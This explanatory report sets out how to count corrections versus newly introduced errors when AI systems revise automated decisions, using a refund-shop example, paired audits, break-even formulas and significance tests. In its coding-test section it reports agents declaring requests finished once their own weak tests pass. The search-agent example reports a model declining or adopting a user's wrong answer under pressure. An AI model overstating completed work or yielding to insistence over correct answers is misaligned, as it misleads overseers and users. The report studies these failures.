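# AI corrections and newly introduced errors in automated decisions: telling them apart, weighing them and undoing them

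## What counts as a correction and what counts as a new error

When an AI system revises an existing output, a *correction* changes a wrong output to a right one, and an *introduced error* changes a right output to a wrong one. Most revision procedures produce some of each, but overall accuracy, the usual measure for judging them, shows only the difference between the two. That may be enough when a person reads both versions and picks one, but it is much less adequate when software acts on the revised version immediately. If a revision wrongly refuses one customer's valid claim, correcting another customer's claim does not help the first customer.

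### The decision and the revision

An online shop might use software to handle refunds. When a customer sends in a claim, a program reads the order, the delivery date and the customer's message and gives a verdict, "pay" or "refuse". The shop then adds a second pass, in which a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) reads the same file along with the first verdict and may replace that verdict. The final verdict goes to the payment system without being checked by an employee.

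An *automated decision* is one that software makes or largely settles, such as paying or refusing the claim, changing a customer's record or running a command on a server. Privacy law uses narrower terms because it concerns decisions about people. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in March 2026, says that the reviewer must have the authority to alter the decision and must step in before the organisation applies it to the person. Spot checks on a sample of cases are not enough. California's rules also cover technology that "substantially" replaces human decisionmaking, as the state's privacy agency explains in CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*. Both regimes would therefore probably still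 cover the shop if an employee clicked "confirm" on every refund verdict.

The language model's re-reading is a *revision step*, meaning any operation that may replace an existing output. In the common form, which Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a model gives an initial response, a model produces feedback on it, and a model writes a refined response using the feedback. Some systems skip the feedback and rewrite directly. One model may do all the work, or a different model may give the feedback, and the feedback may draw on outside help such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Editing by an agent is also a revision step, as is rerunning old cases through a new model version.

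Here "correction" always means that one wrong output became right. Researchers also use the word for procedures, whatever their result. They call the whole procedure "self-correction", and *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) uses "post-hoc correction" for any refining of an output after the model has generated it. Both terms describe the procedure's purpose, so a paper can report without contradiction that self-correction made the answers worse.

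### Four outcomes

Compare each refund verdict before and after the re-reading, and there are only four possibilities.

- The first verdict on a valid claim is "pay", and the re-reader leaves it alone. The output was right and stays right.
- The program misreads the delivery date and refuses a valid claim; the re-reader catches the slip and pays. This is a correction.
- The first verdict is "pay", rightly, and the re-reader misapplies the 30-day limit and refuses. This is an introduced error.
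- The program refuses a valid claim and so does the re-reader. This is a *persistent error*, an output that is wrong both before and after.

An answer can change and still be a persistent error. If a shop owes a customer £50, revising the output from £30 to £40 replaces one wrong answer with another.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 claims and the first program gets 900 right. The re-reader corrects 40 of the 100 wrong verdicts and makes 40 of the 900 right ones wrong. Accuracy is still 90%, as it would be if the re-reader had changed nothing, but 80 customers now have a different answer, and for 40 of them it is wrong.

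Real tests show the same thing. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, by asking them to reconsider their answers with no new information. The results below are for three of them on the same 1,319 school-level arithmetic problems.

| | OLMo-3-7B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and kept | 533 | 1,189 | 186 |
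| Corrections | 0 | 27 | 381 |
| Introduced errors | 0 | 31 | 44 |
| Persistent errors | 786 | 72 | 708 |
| Right before → right after | 533 → 533 | 1,220 → 1,216 | 230 → 567 |

Accuracy hardly moves for either OLMo or Phi in the bottom row, but for different reasons. OLMo's answers didn't change. The procedure kept the first answer unless the second pass called for a change, and it kept the answer in 1,301 cases, 432 of them by default. In contrast, 58 of Phi's answers switched between right and wrong, and the switches nearly cancelled out. (Many of Phi's reasoning passages hit a length limit before they finished, so the switches may be specific to that set-up.) Llama became much more accurate, but it still changed 44 of its 230 initially correct answers to wrong ones, nearly one in five. A fall in accuracy can likewise hide a model's ability to correct its mistakes. On a set of yes/no reading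 questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B was less accurate after revision, with 159 introduced errors, but it also made 122 corrections.

In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science problems, revision worsened 342 answers and improved 233 across five models. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had "fixed" a fault that was not there. A model rechecking a refund decision makes the same mistake when it sees a missed deadline where there is none.

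All four labels depend on a *checker* (a test, a source comparison, a person or another model that labels outputs right or wrong) and on what the checker treats as the truth. Suppose the shop's file gives 3 May as the delivery date, but the parcel arrived on 9 May. A revised verdict that relies on the customer's photo of the parcel could count as a correction if the checker uses the actual date, or as an introduced error if it uses the file. The shop therefore has to choose its standard for the truth before it counts corrections and errors.

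### Introduced errors and hallucinations

In this report, a *hallucination* is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. This is narrower than the common use of the word for any mistake by a language model, and it covers both a recent and an older research definition. OpenAI's page *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", and the 2025 research paper of the same name treats them as a special case of error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. In work on summaries, even a true statement could count as a hallucination if the document did not support it.

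Researchers define "hallucination" in different ways. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so.

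Identifying an introduced error requires comparing the outputs before and after revision, whereas a hallucination is a property of a single statement. An introduced error may therefore be a hallucination or some other kind of mistake, and revision can add a hallucination, remove one or leave one in place.

A hallucination may be there from the start. The refund program's summary of a claim might mention damage that no document in the file records, and the re-reader might repeat it. Whether a second look helps seems to depend on the kind of hallucination. Kim and colleagues reword the question several times without adding information. If some wording brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never signals doubt, they call it a "confabulation". Remedies worked far better on semantic illusions, so a re-reader with no new information is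 likely to leave many confabulations in place as persistent errors.

A revision may also introduce a hallucination. *Automatic post-editing* is a revision step in which a model improves a machine translation. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026), the model edited with the whole document as context. Almost all the sentences with extreme scores on a measure of editing contained fluent phrases that did not belong there. In the paper's example, the model had taken them from elsewhere in the document.

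A revision can remove a hallucination without being a correction. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three ways of repairing answers that a model had written from retrieved documents. All three lowered the share of answers that judges labelled hallucinatory. But in one case the repair replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence about its menu, which was supported but did not address the ambiance.

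Many introduced errors involve no hallucination. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gives a rare breakdown of what replaces correct answers. The experiment compares answers with and without a misleading hint, which is not strictly a before-and-after revision, but the pattern carries over. One model, gpt-oss, answered 468 items correctly without a hint. When a user insisted on another answer, it failed to give the correct answer on 67 of them. It declined to answer in 34 of those cases, adopted the user's suggestion in 19, gave some other wrong answer in 12, and gave no single answer in two. Similarly, if the shop's re-reader replaces a correct "pay" with "unable to decide", the customer loses a correct verdict even though the re-reader has stated nothing false.

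Definitions disagree about the harder cases, which are confident wrong answers. Kim and colleagues call a confident wrong answer a hallucination. Liu and colleagues use the word only for false claims about the world the task assumes, which excludes planning errors, where the system has the facts right but picks the wrong action. If the re-reader reports the date, the item and the policy correctly but then sends the refund to store credit when the customer was due cash, it has made an error but has not hallucinated under Liu and colleagues' definition. Their narrower definition seems more helpful here, because a fact-checker would find nothing wrong in the re-reader's statements.

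In the reverse case, the re-reader keeps a correct "pay" verdict but attaches an invented reason. The output is still right if it consists only of the verdict, but the revision has introduced an error if the output includes the letter to the customer. Whoever does the counting therefore has to decide first what counts as the output.

### Wrong outputs, wrong decisions and what can be undone

A decision can be right even when the output behind it is wrong. Suppose a program calculates that 12 days have passed since delivery, when the true figure is 21. If the shop's refund limit is 30 days, the customer gets the refund either way, so correcting 12 to 21 changes nothing for them. Changing 21 to 31 would be a new error, and the customer would lose the refund. A correct output can also lead to a wrong decision, for example if the program correctly gives 21 days but the payment software still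 applies last year's 14-day limit. Relatedly, the ICO's view is that a system isn't making its own decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, such as which payment cards a business accepts.

A change is easier to undo before the software acts on it. While the verdict is only an entry in a database, the shop can restore the earlier value (a *rollback*) if it kept that value. Once the money has left, the shop can ask for it back but may not get it. The shop can reverse a wrongful refusal by paying later, but by then the customer may have given up or missed a bill. The ICO mentions an automated freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud, which "may have knock-on effects elsewhere". Lifting the freeze restores access to the account but doesn't undo those effects. Two introduced errors that count the same in a table can therefore do very different amounts of harm,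 depending on whether someone notices them before the software acts.

### Where the distinction came from

Two lines of research arrived at this way of counting. The older one concerns replacing one model with another. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied software that labels images, motivated by the annoyance of a "new and improved" photo program that makes mistakes the old one never made. They called it a *negative flip* when the new model gets a case wrong that the old model got right. In one example, they trained the same network twice from different random starting points. Both copies scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences were half corrections and half new errors, replacing one copy with the other would introduce an error on about one image in twenty without changing overall accuracy.

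Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found much the same in language models after compression, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. In their main comparison, accuracy moved by two points at most, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The switches in each direction nearly balanced, even though there are usually more right answers to spoil. The researchers attribute this to wrong answers tending to have a smaller lead over the other options, so that a small disturbance changes them more often. In one compressed model, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, against 5.0% of the right ones, and on a four-option question a changed wrong answer has roughly a one-in-three chance or better of becoming right. Ordinary upgrades also switch answers between right and wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under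 Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives the case of a model that named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and whose successor named the howler monkey.

The other line of research concerns models that revise their own answers. Early papers reported large gains, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some of the experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so revision could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the arithmetic problems that Zhang later used. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision, and more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and the newer models in Zhang's study often do gain from a second pass. Even so, gains measured with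 an answer key are a poor guide to live decisions, such as a shop's ruling on a refund claim, where no key exists.

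## Measuring both rates from before-and-after results

The shop can make an answer key for a sample of old refund claims by asking experienced staff to settle each one. It can then count how many wrong verdicts the re-reader corrects and how many right ones it changes to wrong ones. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to set up the comparison properly and to judge how much the shop can conclude from a sample of a given size.

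### The procedure

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) describes a careful version of the method, called a "paired audit". For the shop, it has five steps.

1. Fix the revision step. The model, its instructions, its settings and the kind of material it reads must stay the same throughout, because changing any of them creates a different step with different rates.
2. Take a sample of claims and save the first verdict on each. Run the re-reader on the same claims and save the final verdicts.
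3. Judge both sets of verdicts by one rule, chosen in advance. The rule doesn't have to be a match with a model answer. When Reitich had a model revise programs that already worked, the rule was whether each program still passed its tests.
4. Put each claim into one of the four cells: right and kept, correction, introduced error or persistent error.
5. Calculate the rates. The correction rate, c, is the number of corrections divided by the number of verdicts that were wrong at the start. The introduction rate, e, is the number of introduced errors divided by the number that were right at the start.

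Because the two rates have different denominators, a sample usually gives a more precise estimate of one than of the other. If the first program is right 95% of the time, a sample of 2,000 claims has 1,900 for estimating e but only 100 for estimating c. An observed c of 40% would then be compatible with a true value of about 30% to 50%.

### The accounting formula and the break-even point

Let p be the baseline accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right before revision. A share 1 − p starts out wrong, and the re-reader corrects a fraction c of it, which adds (1 − p)c to accuracy. A share p starts out right, and the re-reader spoils a fraction e of it, which takes away pe. Therefore:

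change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pe

This is bookkeeping, so it holds exactly for any set of cases whose four cells are known. Accuracy rises if the first term is larger than the second, which is the same as:

c / e > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of right outputs for each wrong one. It is 3 when the baseline accuracy is 75%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. As Reitich points out, at 95% a step with an introduction rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong output. Reitich credits Aofan Liu and Jingxiang Meng with deriving the same formula independently in 2026.

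Suppose the re-reader has c = 0.40 and e = 0.03, and the shop runs it on 2,000 claims. The table shows the results for two first programs, one more accurate than the other.

| | Less accurate first program | More accurate first program |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| Wrong before revision | 200 | 100 |
| Corrections | 80 | 40 |
| Introduced errors | 54 | 57 |
| Net change | +26 | −17 |
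| Accuracy | 90% → 91.3% | 95% → 94.15% |

The same re-reader helps in one column and does harm in the other. It breaks even at a baseline accuracy of c / (c + e), here 93%. A shop that improves its first program past that point may therefore have to switch off a re-reader that used to help, even though the re-reader is no worse than before. The shop should measure both rates again, since the errors the better program still makes may be harder to correct.

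Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, found this effect in language models that answered school arithmetic problems and then reconsidered. Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell even though it spoiled only 3.2% of its right answers, compared with Llama's 8.3%, because it had few wrong answers to correct. GPT-4 Turbo's rates of correcting and spoiling answers would have raised accuracy by nearly five points from Llama's baseline, and Llama's rates would have lowered it by about five from GPT-4 Turbo's. Both models are old, but the same calculation applies to any model.

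Yang and colleagues also propose a single score meant to remove the influence of baseline accuracy. In the notation used here, it equals 0.5 + c/(2p) − e/(2(1 − p)). The score still falls as p rises with c and e fixed, so it can't replace the two separate rates.

When a revision step rewrites only the outputs that a detector flags, c is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags, multiplied by the share of those that the rewrite repairs. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applies such a step to language models' claims about molecular formulas. The models got 22% of the formulas wrong, the detector flagged 82% of those, and 97% of the repairs worked. If the repairs broke nothing else, 4.5% of the formulas should have stayed wrong, and 4% did. Splitting c this way also shows that only better detection could raise it by much, because 97% of repairs already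 work.

### Whether the difference could be chance

A net gain of 26 in 2,000 claims might be luck. The usual check is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that changed between right and wrong, because the unchanged cases don't help to show whether corrections outnumber introduced errors.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with a small example. Two methods attempt the same 20 problems, and on 11 of them both succeed or both fail. Of the other nine, the new method fixes eight and breaks one. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, like heads and tails in nine fair coin tosses, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur with probability 20/512, or about 4%. This probability is the test's P-value, which is unrelated to the baseline accuracy p.

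For larger numbers there is a shortcut:

z = (corrections − introduced errors) / √(corrections + introduced errors)

For the less accurate first program, z is 26/√134, or about 2.25, which gives a P-value of about 0.025. For the more accurate one, z is −17/√97, or about −1.73, and the P-value is about 0.08. By the common 0.05 convention, the gain is statistically significant and the loss isn't. The best estimate for the more accurate program is still a loss, though, and the shop would want evidence of a gain before letting the re-reader change verdicts.

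Statisticians use several versions of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared them in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The shortcut exceeded that rate in 29% of the scenarios, but its worst rate was only 5.4%. The exact coin-tossing version never went above 3.7%, but a rate that far below 5% means it misses more real differences. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact version and prefer a "mid-P" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact version's two-sided P-value. The mid-P version never exceeded 5% in their scenarios.

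The choice between the shortcut and the exact version matters mostly when the P-value is near the significance cutoff. On the shop's figures, the exact version gives P-values of about 0.03 and 0.10, which wouldn't change either conclusion. In one of the paper's medical examples, 16 patients improved and six got worse, and the P-value was 0.033 by the shortcut but 0.053 by the exact version.

The shop can also work out in advance how many claims it needs. If d is the share of cases it expects to change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and δ is the expected change in accuracy, then a sample of about 7.85 × d / δ² gives an 80% chance of a significant result. For the first two programs in the example, that is about 3,100 and 5,300 claims, so a sample of 2,000 was rather small for both. The required number grows quickly as δ shrinks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*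 (2026) reports on two models that disagreed on 241 questions of a common-sense test, where one was right on 121 of them and the other on 120. Detecting a difference that small would take about 2.4 million questions.

These calculations assume independent cases. Forty claims about one lost lorry-load are not independent, because the re-reader will probably treat them all alike. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends error estimates that account for such clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which uses several wordings of each question, resamples whole questions rather than individual wordings.

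As a control, the second of these papers also compares two samples from the same unchanged model. If the shop's first program is a language model with some randomness, running it again without any re-reader would "correct" some verdicts and "spoil" others. The shop needs to know how many before it credits the re-reader with 80 corrections.

### When the sample contains no introduced errors

If the re-reader goes through 600 right verdicts and spoils none, its introduction rate, e, might still be 0.5%. At that rate, the chance of 600 clean results is 0.995 to the power 600, or about 5%. So the sample only shows, with 95% confidence, that e is below about 0.5%. When no errors are found in a sample of more than about 30 cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives this limit approximately. Showing that e is below 0.1% would take 3,000 right verdicts with no introduced errors.

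Half a per cent can matter, since it would mean nine or ten new mistakes among 1,900 right verdicts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same shortcut and also tells them to ask how thoroughly a study's investigators looked for harm. Likewise, skimming 600 refund letters gives weaker evidence than checking each one carefully.

A recent experiment shows that a result of zero may establish little. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback*, Su and Su (2026) used a calculator to find false equations in a model's worked solutions, then asked the model to revise. One version of the feedback reported every false equation. A "scoped" version reported only those the model seemed to be asserting, leaving out any it had merely quoted or already withdrawn. A third was a general request to review the answer. Before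 revising, the model had 124 right answers and 76 wrong ones on 200 arithmetic problems.

| Feedback | Corrections (of 76) | Introduced errors (of 124) | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General review | 2 | 1 | 125 |
| Every false equation | 5 | 3 | 126 |
| Scoped | 1 | 0 | 125 |

Scoped feedback introduced no errors here or in three further tests. But Su and Su calculate that its true rate of introducing errors on the 200 problems could be as high as 2.9%, and in the smaller tests the upper limit reached 10.9%. (Their interval is two-sided, so the shortcut is nearer 3.7 divided by the number of cases.) Three introduced errors against none is also weak evidence that scoped feedback is safer, because if both methods were equally likely to introduce errors, all three would fall on the same side a quarter of the time. Scoped feedback also made fewer corrections than unfiltered feedback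 in every test, and a step that rarely changes anything has few chances to introduce an error.

### The rates belong to the whole set-up

The rates c and e are not necessarily fixed properties of a model. Reitich tested whether they are, using two open-weight models, Mistral and Llama 3.2, on 500 arithmetic problems. One model answered each problem alone, then again after reading the other's worked solution. The models then swapped roles.

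| | Llama answers, Mistral helps | Mistral answers, Llama helps |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 32 of 81 (c = 0.40) | 263 of 327 (c = 0.80) |
| Introduced errors | 114 of 419 (e = 0.27) | 10 of 173 (e = 0.06) |
| Accuracy | 83.8% → 67.4% | 34.6% → 85.2% |

Llama lost 16 points by reading Mistral's solutions, while Mistral gained 51 by reading Llama's. Their different baselines don't explain this, because a model that began at Llama's 83.8% would still have gained about eight points at the second column's rates. A likelier reason is that Mistral, which solved only a third of the problems alone, often supplied wrong solutions and Llama followed them, although the counts can't prove it. The shop would therefore need to measure again if its re-reader started to receive notes from another system, even if the re-reader itself stayed the same.

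The mix of cases also affects how well the rates predict accuracy. Reitich's arithmetic problems came in five levels, from simple sums to deeply nested ones. Reitich measured the rates on two batches of problems and used them to predict accuracy after revision on a third, with Llama helping Mistral. When the third batch had the same mix of levels, one pooled pair of rates was enough, and the predictions missed by 0.8 percentage points on average. When Reitich reweighted the batch to represent a single level, the pooled rates missed by 7.1 points on average, while separate rates for each level missed by 3.8.

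The pooled rates did well on the original mix partly because they were too optimistic for some levels and too pessimistic for others, and the errors cancelled out. They failed on the new mixes even though the calculation used the correct baseline accuracy, p, for each, so updating p alone isn't enough. A shop that measures its rates on a month of clothing returns can't assume they will hold for electronics after Christmas.

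Separate rates help only if the groups really differ and each group has enough cases, including enough wrong ones to estimate c. When Reitich sorted 1,319 word problems by length, with about 260 in each group, the differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance. In that test, the revision step was a model choosing between two candidate answers, so other steps might show clearer differences. The shop would probably do better to group claims by something that plausibly affects the verdict, such as whether the file contains photos, than by something that is just easy to count.

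### Common mistakes and the direction of the error

Many reports give only the accuracy before and after revision. These totals don't show how many errors were corrected or introduced, but they do limit the possible counts. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 got 191 of 200 arithmetic problems right at first and 183 after one round of revision. Reitich used these figures to calculate the possible counts. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so there were between 0 and 9 corrections. The total fell by eight, so there were eight more introduced errors than corrections, or between 8 and 17. The introduction rate was therefore between about 4% and 9%, but the correction rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%. In another run, revision was guided by the answer key and could not spoil a right answer. The total rose from 191 to 195, so there must have been exactly four corrections.

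Treating the two totals as separate samples also wastes evidence. For the shop's rise from 1,800 to 1,826 right verdicts, an ordinary comparison of two percentages gives a P-value of about 0.16, whereas McNemar's test gives 0.025. The problem is worse if the before and after figures do come from different claims, because a month of easier or harder claims can make the revision look like a success or a failure when it was neither.

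If the re-reader produces an output that the payment software can't interpret, leaving that claim out of the count makes the re-reader look better on both measures, because it removes right verdicts that the revision spoiled and wrong ones that it failed to correct. The effect can be large. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tested a model on 717 claims that a small change had turned from true to false. Software could read the model's answer for only 175 of them, and 73.7% of those answers were right. Counting unreadable answers as wrong lowered the figure to 18.0%. *JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals and unreadable answers as wrong, as Zhang does, and the shop should do the same.

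It should also count them separately, because a change in readability can look like a change of mind. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = net change among cases readable both times + right answers gained when an unreadable output becomes readable − right answers lost when a readable output becomes unreadable

In tests of models reviewing their own answers, the same model on the same task could appear to gain or lose from revision depending on the prompts. Revision seemed to do harm when the prompts often led to a cut-off second answer, and seemed to help when the prompts were repaired and the remaining failures were mostly in the first answer. Among answers that were readable both times, the net change was small with either set of prompts. In a smaller check on two much larger models, that net change was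 zero in all five combinations of model and task, although overall accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points.

For the shop, a verdict that goes from unreadable to right is still a correction, because the customer gets the money. But a stricter output format might produce the same correction without a second review of every claim, which risks turning right verdicts wrong. Chen and colleagues tested something similar by forcing a readable answer from reasoning that a model had already written. In the typical case, this removed 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and its effect among answers that were readable both before and after.

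Changing the success rule between the two measurements can bias the result in either direction. If the shop accepts only the exact word "pay" from the first program but also accepts "refund approved" from the re-reader, it will count corrections that never happened. A stricter rule for the re-reader would make it count introduced errors that never happened. The choice of which text to score matters just as much, and the shop should score the verdict that reaches the payment system. Under Zhang's rule of keeping the first answer by default, the accuracy of Olmo-3.1-32B went from 47.5% to 48.6%. Scoring whatever answer appeared in the second response would have given 26.8%.

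The last mistake is to score a checker's verdict as if it were a revised output. Suppose the second model doesn't rewrite refund decisions but only marks them "correct" or "incorrect", and someone enters those marks in the "after" column. A wrong refusal that the model marks "correct" then looks like a correction, when the model has in fact missed an error. A model that approved everything would appear to correct every wrong verdict and spoil none. Reitich therefore keeps verdict-only checking out of the paired audit and describes it by its false alarms and misses. (A checker can also go wrong when it supplies the answer key, which is a separate problem.)

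### Other names and other denominators

Published figures for corrections and introduced errors are hard to compare, because researchers use different names and sometimes divide by different totals. *Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026), on training models to correct themselves, reports repairs of 6.4% and regressions of 1.7%. Both are shares of all answers, so the difference, 4.7 points, is the gain in accuracy. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) uses the same denominator for its "flip rates". *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), on diagnosis from unclear images, reports that in one condition 45.9% of initially wrong predictions were corrected and 11.8% of initially right ones were harmed. At those rates, the procedure would raise accuracy only if initial accuracy were below about 80%.

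Confusing the two conventions can reverse a conclusion. In the example of 2,000 claims, 1,800 of them initially correct, the 80 corrections are 4% of all claims but 40% of the wrong ones, and the 54 introduced errors are 2.7% of all claims. Someone who put 4% and 2.7% into the formula as c and e would calculate a loss of two points, when accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

| Source | Name for corrections | Name for introduced errors | Divided by |
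|---|---|---|---|
| Reitich | correction rate | corruption rate | initially wrong; initially right |
| Liu and Meng | error correction rate | error introduction rate | initially wrong; initially right |
| Zhang | recovery rate | harm rate | initially wrong; initially right |
| Yang and colleagues | critique score | confidence level, equal to 1 − e | initially wrong; initially right |
| Su and Su | repair | corruption | initially wrong; initially right |
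| *Seeing Is Not Enough* | correction | harm | initially wrong; initially right |
| Chen and colleagues | repair rate | damage rate | wrong or right outputs chosen for revision |
| *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* | repair success | regeneration-break rate | wrong or right outputs flagged for revision |
| *Lifted State Policy Optimization* | repairs | regressions | all cases |
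| *Refining Over Resampling* | wrong-to-correct flip rate | correct-to-wrong flip rate | all cases |
| *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* | fixes | breaks | plain counts |

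## Telling a correction from a new error without an answer key

Staff can determine the correct answers for a sample of old claims, but once the re-reader is running, nobody does this for most new claims. The shop sees only that an output has changed, so it needs another checker to determine whether the change corrected an error or introduced one. The available checkers differ greatly in what they catch.

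### Tests that should start to pass and tests that must keep passing

Computer code is the easiest case because a tester can run it. Coding benchmarks use two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail before the change and should pass after it, so a pass is evidence of a correction. "Pass-to-pass" tests already pass and must keep passing, so a failure reveals an introduced error. The shop could build the same two groups for its refund software from old claims the software used to get wrong and old claims it gets right.

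In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran both kinds of test on ten coding agents. Each agent worked through 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects, and built every change on its own earlier code. The agents completed 66–84% of the individual requests but broke a previously passing test in 23–43% of their attempts at a chain. In *TensorBench* (2026), which measured single changes, 16–37% of the agents' patches broke at least one existing test. The rate doesn't always fall as models improve. Codex 5.4 solved more tasks than Codex 5.3 but broke existing tests in 36.7% of its patches, up from 28.1%.

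Judging a change takes both the tests that passed before it and the tests that failed. In *WideSWE* (2026), which covers changes across several code repositories, an agent using Gemini kept 97% of the passing tests passing but made only 9% of the failing tests pass, so it probably changed little that mattered. The best agent scored 99% and 82% on the same two measures.

Tests also miss errors in any behavior they don't check, and some tests check nothing at all. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) audited a published set of small programming problems and found that its tests defined their checks but never ran them. All 533 reference solutions passed, and so did 252 deliberately faulty programs. When the checks were run, 507 reference solutions passed and no faulty program did. Running each new test on a version known to be wrong would have exposed the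 problem.

Tests that an agent writes for its own work are even weaker. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, although those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. An agent that misreads a request can easily repeat the misreading in its tests.

### Sources, single claims and repeated answers

Nobody can run a refund letter, but a checker can compare it with the customer's file. This catches a wrong date or invented damage. It misses errors in the file itself and says nothing about matters the file doesn't cover. (For editing tasks, a tester can also request a change and then its reversal, and compare the result with the original.)

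The comparison works only if the checker reads the source. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewing systems. One of these, the team's own Skepthical, always retrieves and reads the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, and no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had the same access to the literature but never fetched a paper. Skepthical had no such lead on machine-learning papers, probably because the models had already learned much of that literature in training. A shop's customer files aren't part of any model's training, so the shop should make its checker open them every time.

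A checker can also work from a list of known falsehoods. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models for his own biography, marked the false statements himself and gave the resulting list to five model judges. The most accurate judge found 88% of the falsehoods, and 99% of its flags were right. The weakest found 34%, and only a quarter of its flags were right. Even a perfect judge would miss a falsehood that isn't on the list, so the method is poorly suited to catching errors that a revision has just introduced.

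Claim-by-claim checking tests each statement in a text separately, so that a false one isn't overlooked among true ones. *PremiseCheck* (2026) applies it to the comments that reviewers write about research papers. In one set, 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. The comments it flagged contained errors two to three times as often as randomly chosen ones, so most flags must still have been false alarms. The method was more useful for directing a person's attention. Reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper turned up an error for 40% of the papers with an erroneous comment, compared with 29% when a model judged each comment as a whole. The method can't detect omissions or wrong decisions based on true statements.

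Another option is to ask the same model several times and check whether its answers agree. This exposes errors that vary between attempts, but not a mistake the model makes every time. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight models judge their own answers to mathematics, science and common-sense questions, and rework the ones they judged wrong. The team compared using a single verdict with three ways of combining nine verdicts.

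| Rework the answer if | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single verdict is "wrong" | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| any of nine is "wrong" | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| most of nine are "wrong" | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| all nine are "wrong" | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Taking the majority of nine verdicts was hardly better than relying on one. Stricter and looser rules reduced either missed errors or false alarms, but increased the other. Under every rule, the share of right answers that the models made wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers that they corrected.

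### A second model as judge

A second model can judge almost any output, even one with no tests or source document to check it against. Published hallucination rates often rely on such judges. The accuracy of these judges depends heavily on what they are judging.

Farrag gave six recent models short Python and Java programs and asked whether each met its written requirement. The models accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs. They rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked for a verdict alone, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix. These two rejection rates were initially 10.6% and 16.0%, but many of the programs labelled "correct" turned out to be faulty, and the models had been right to reject them.

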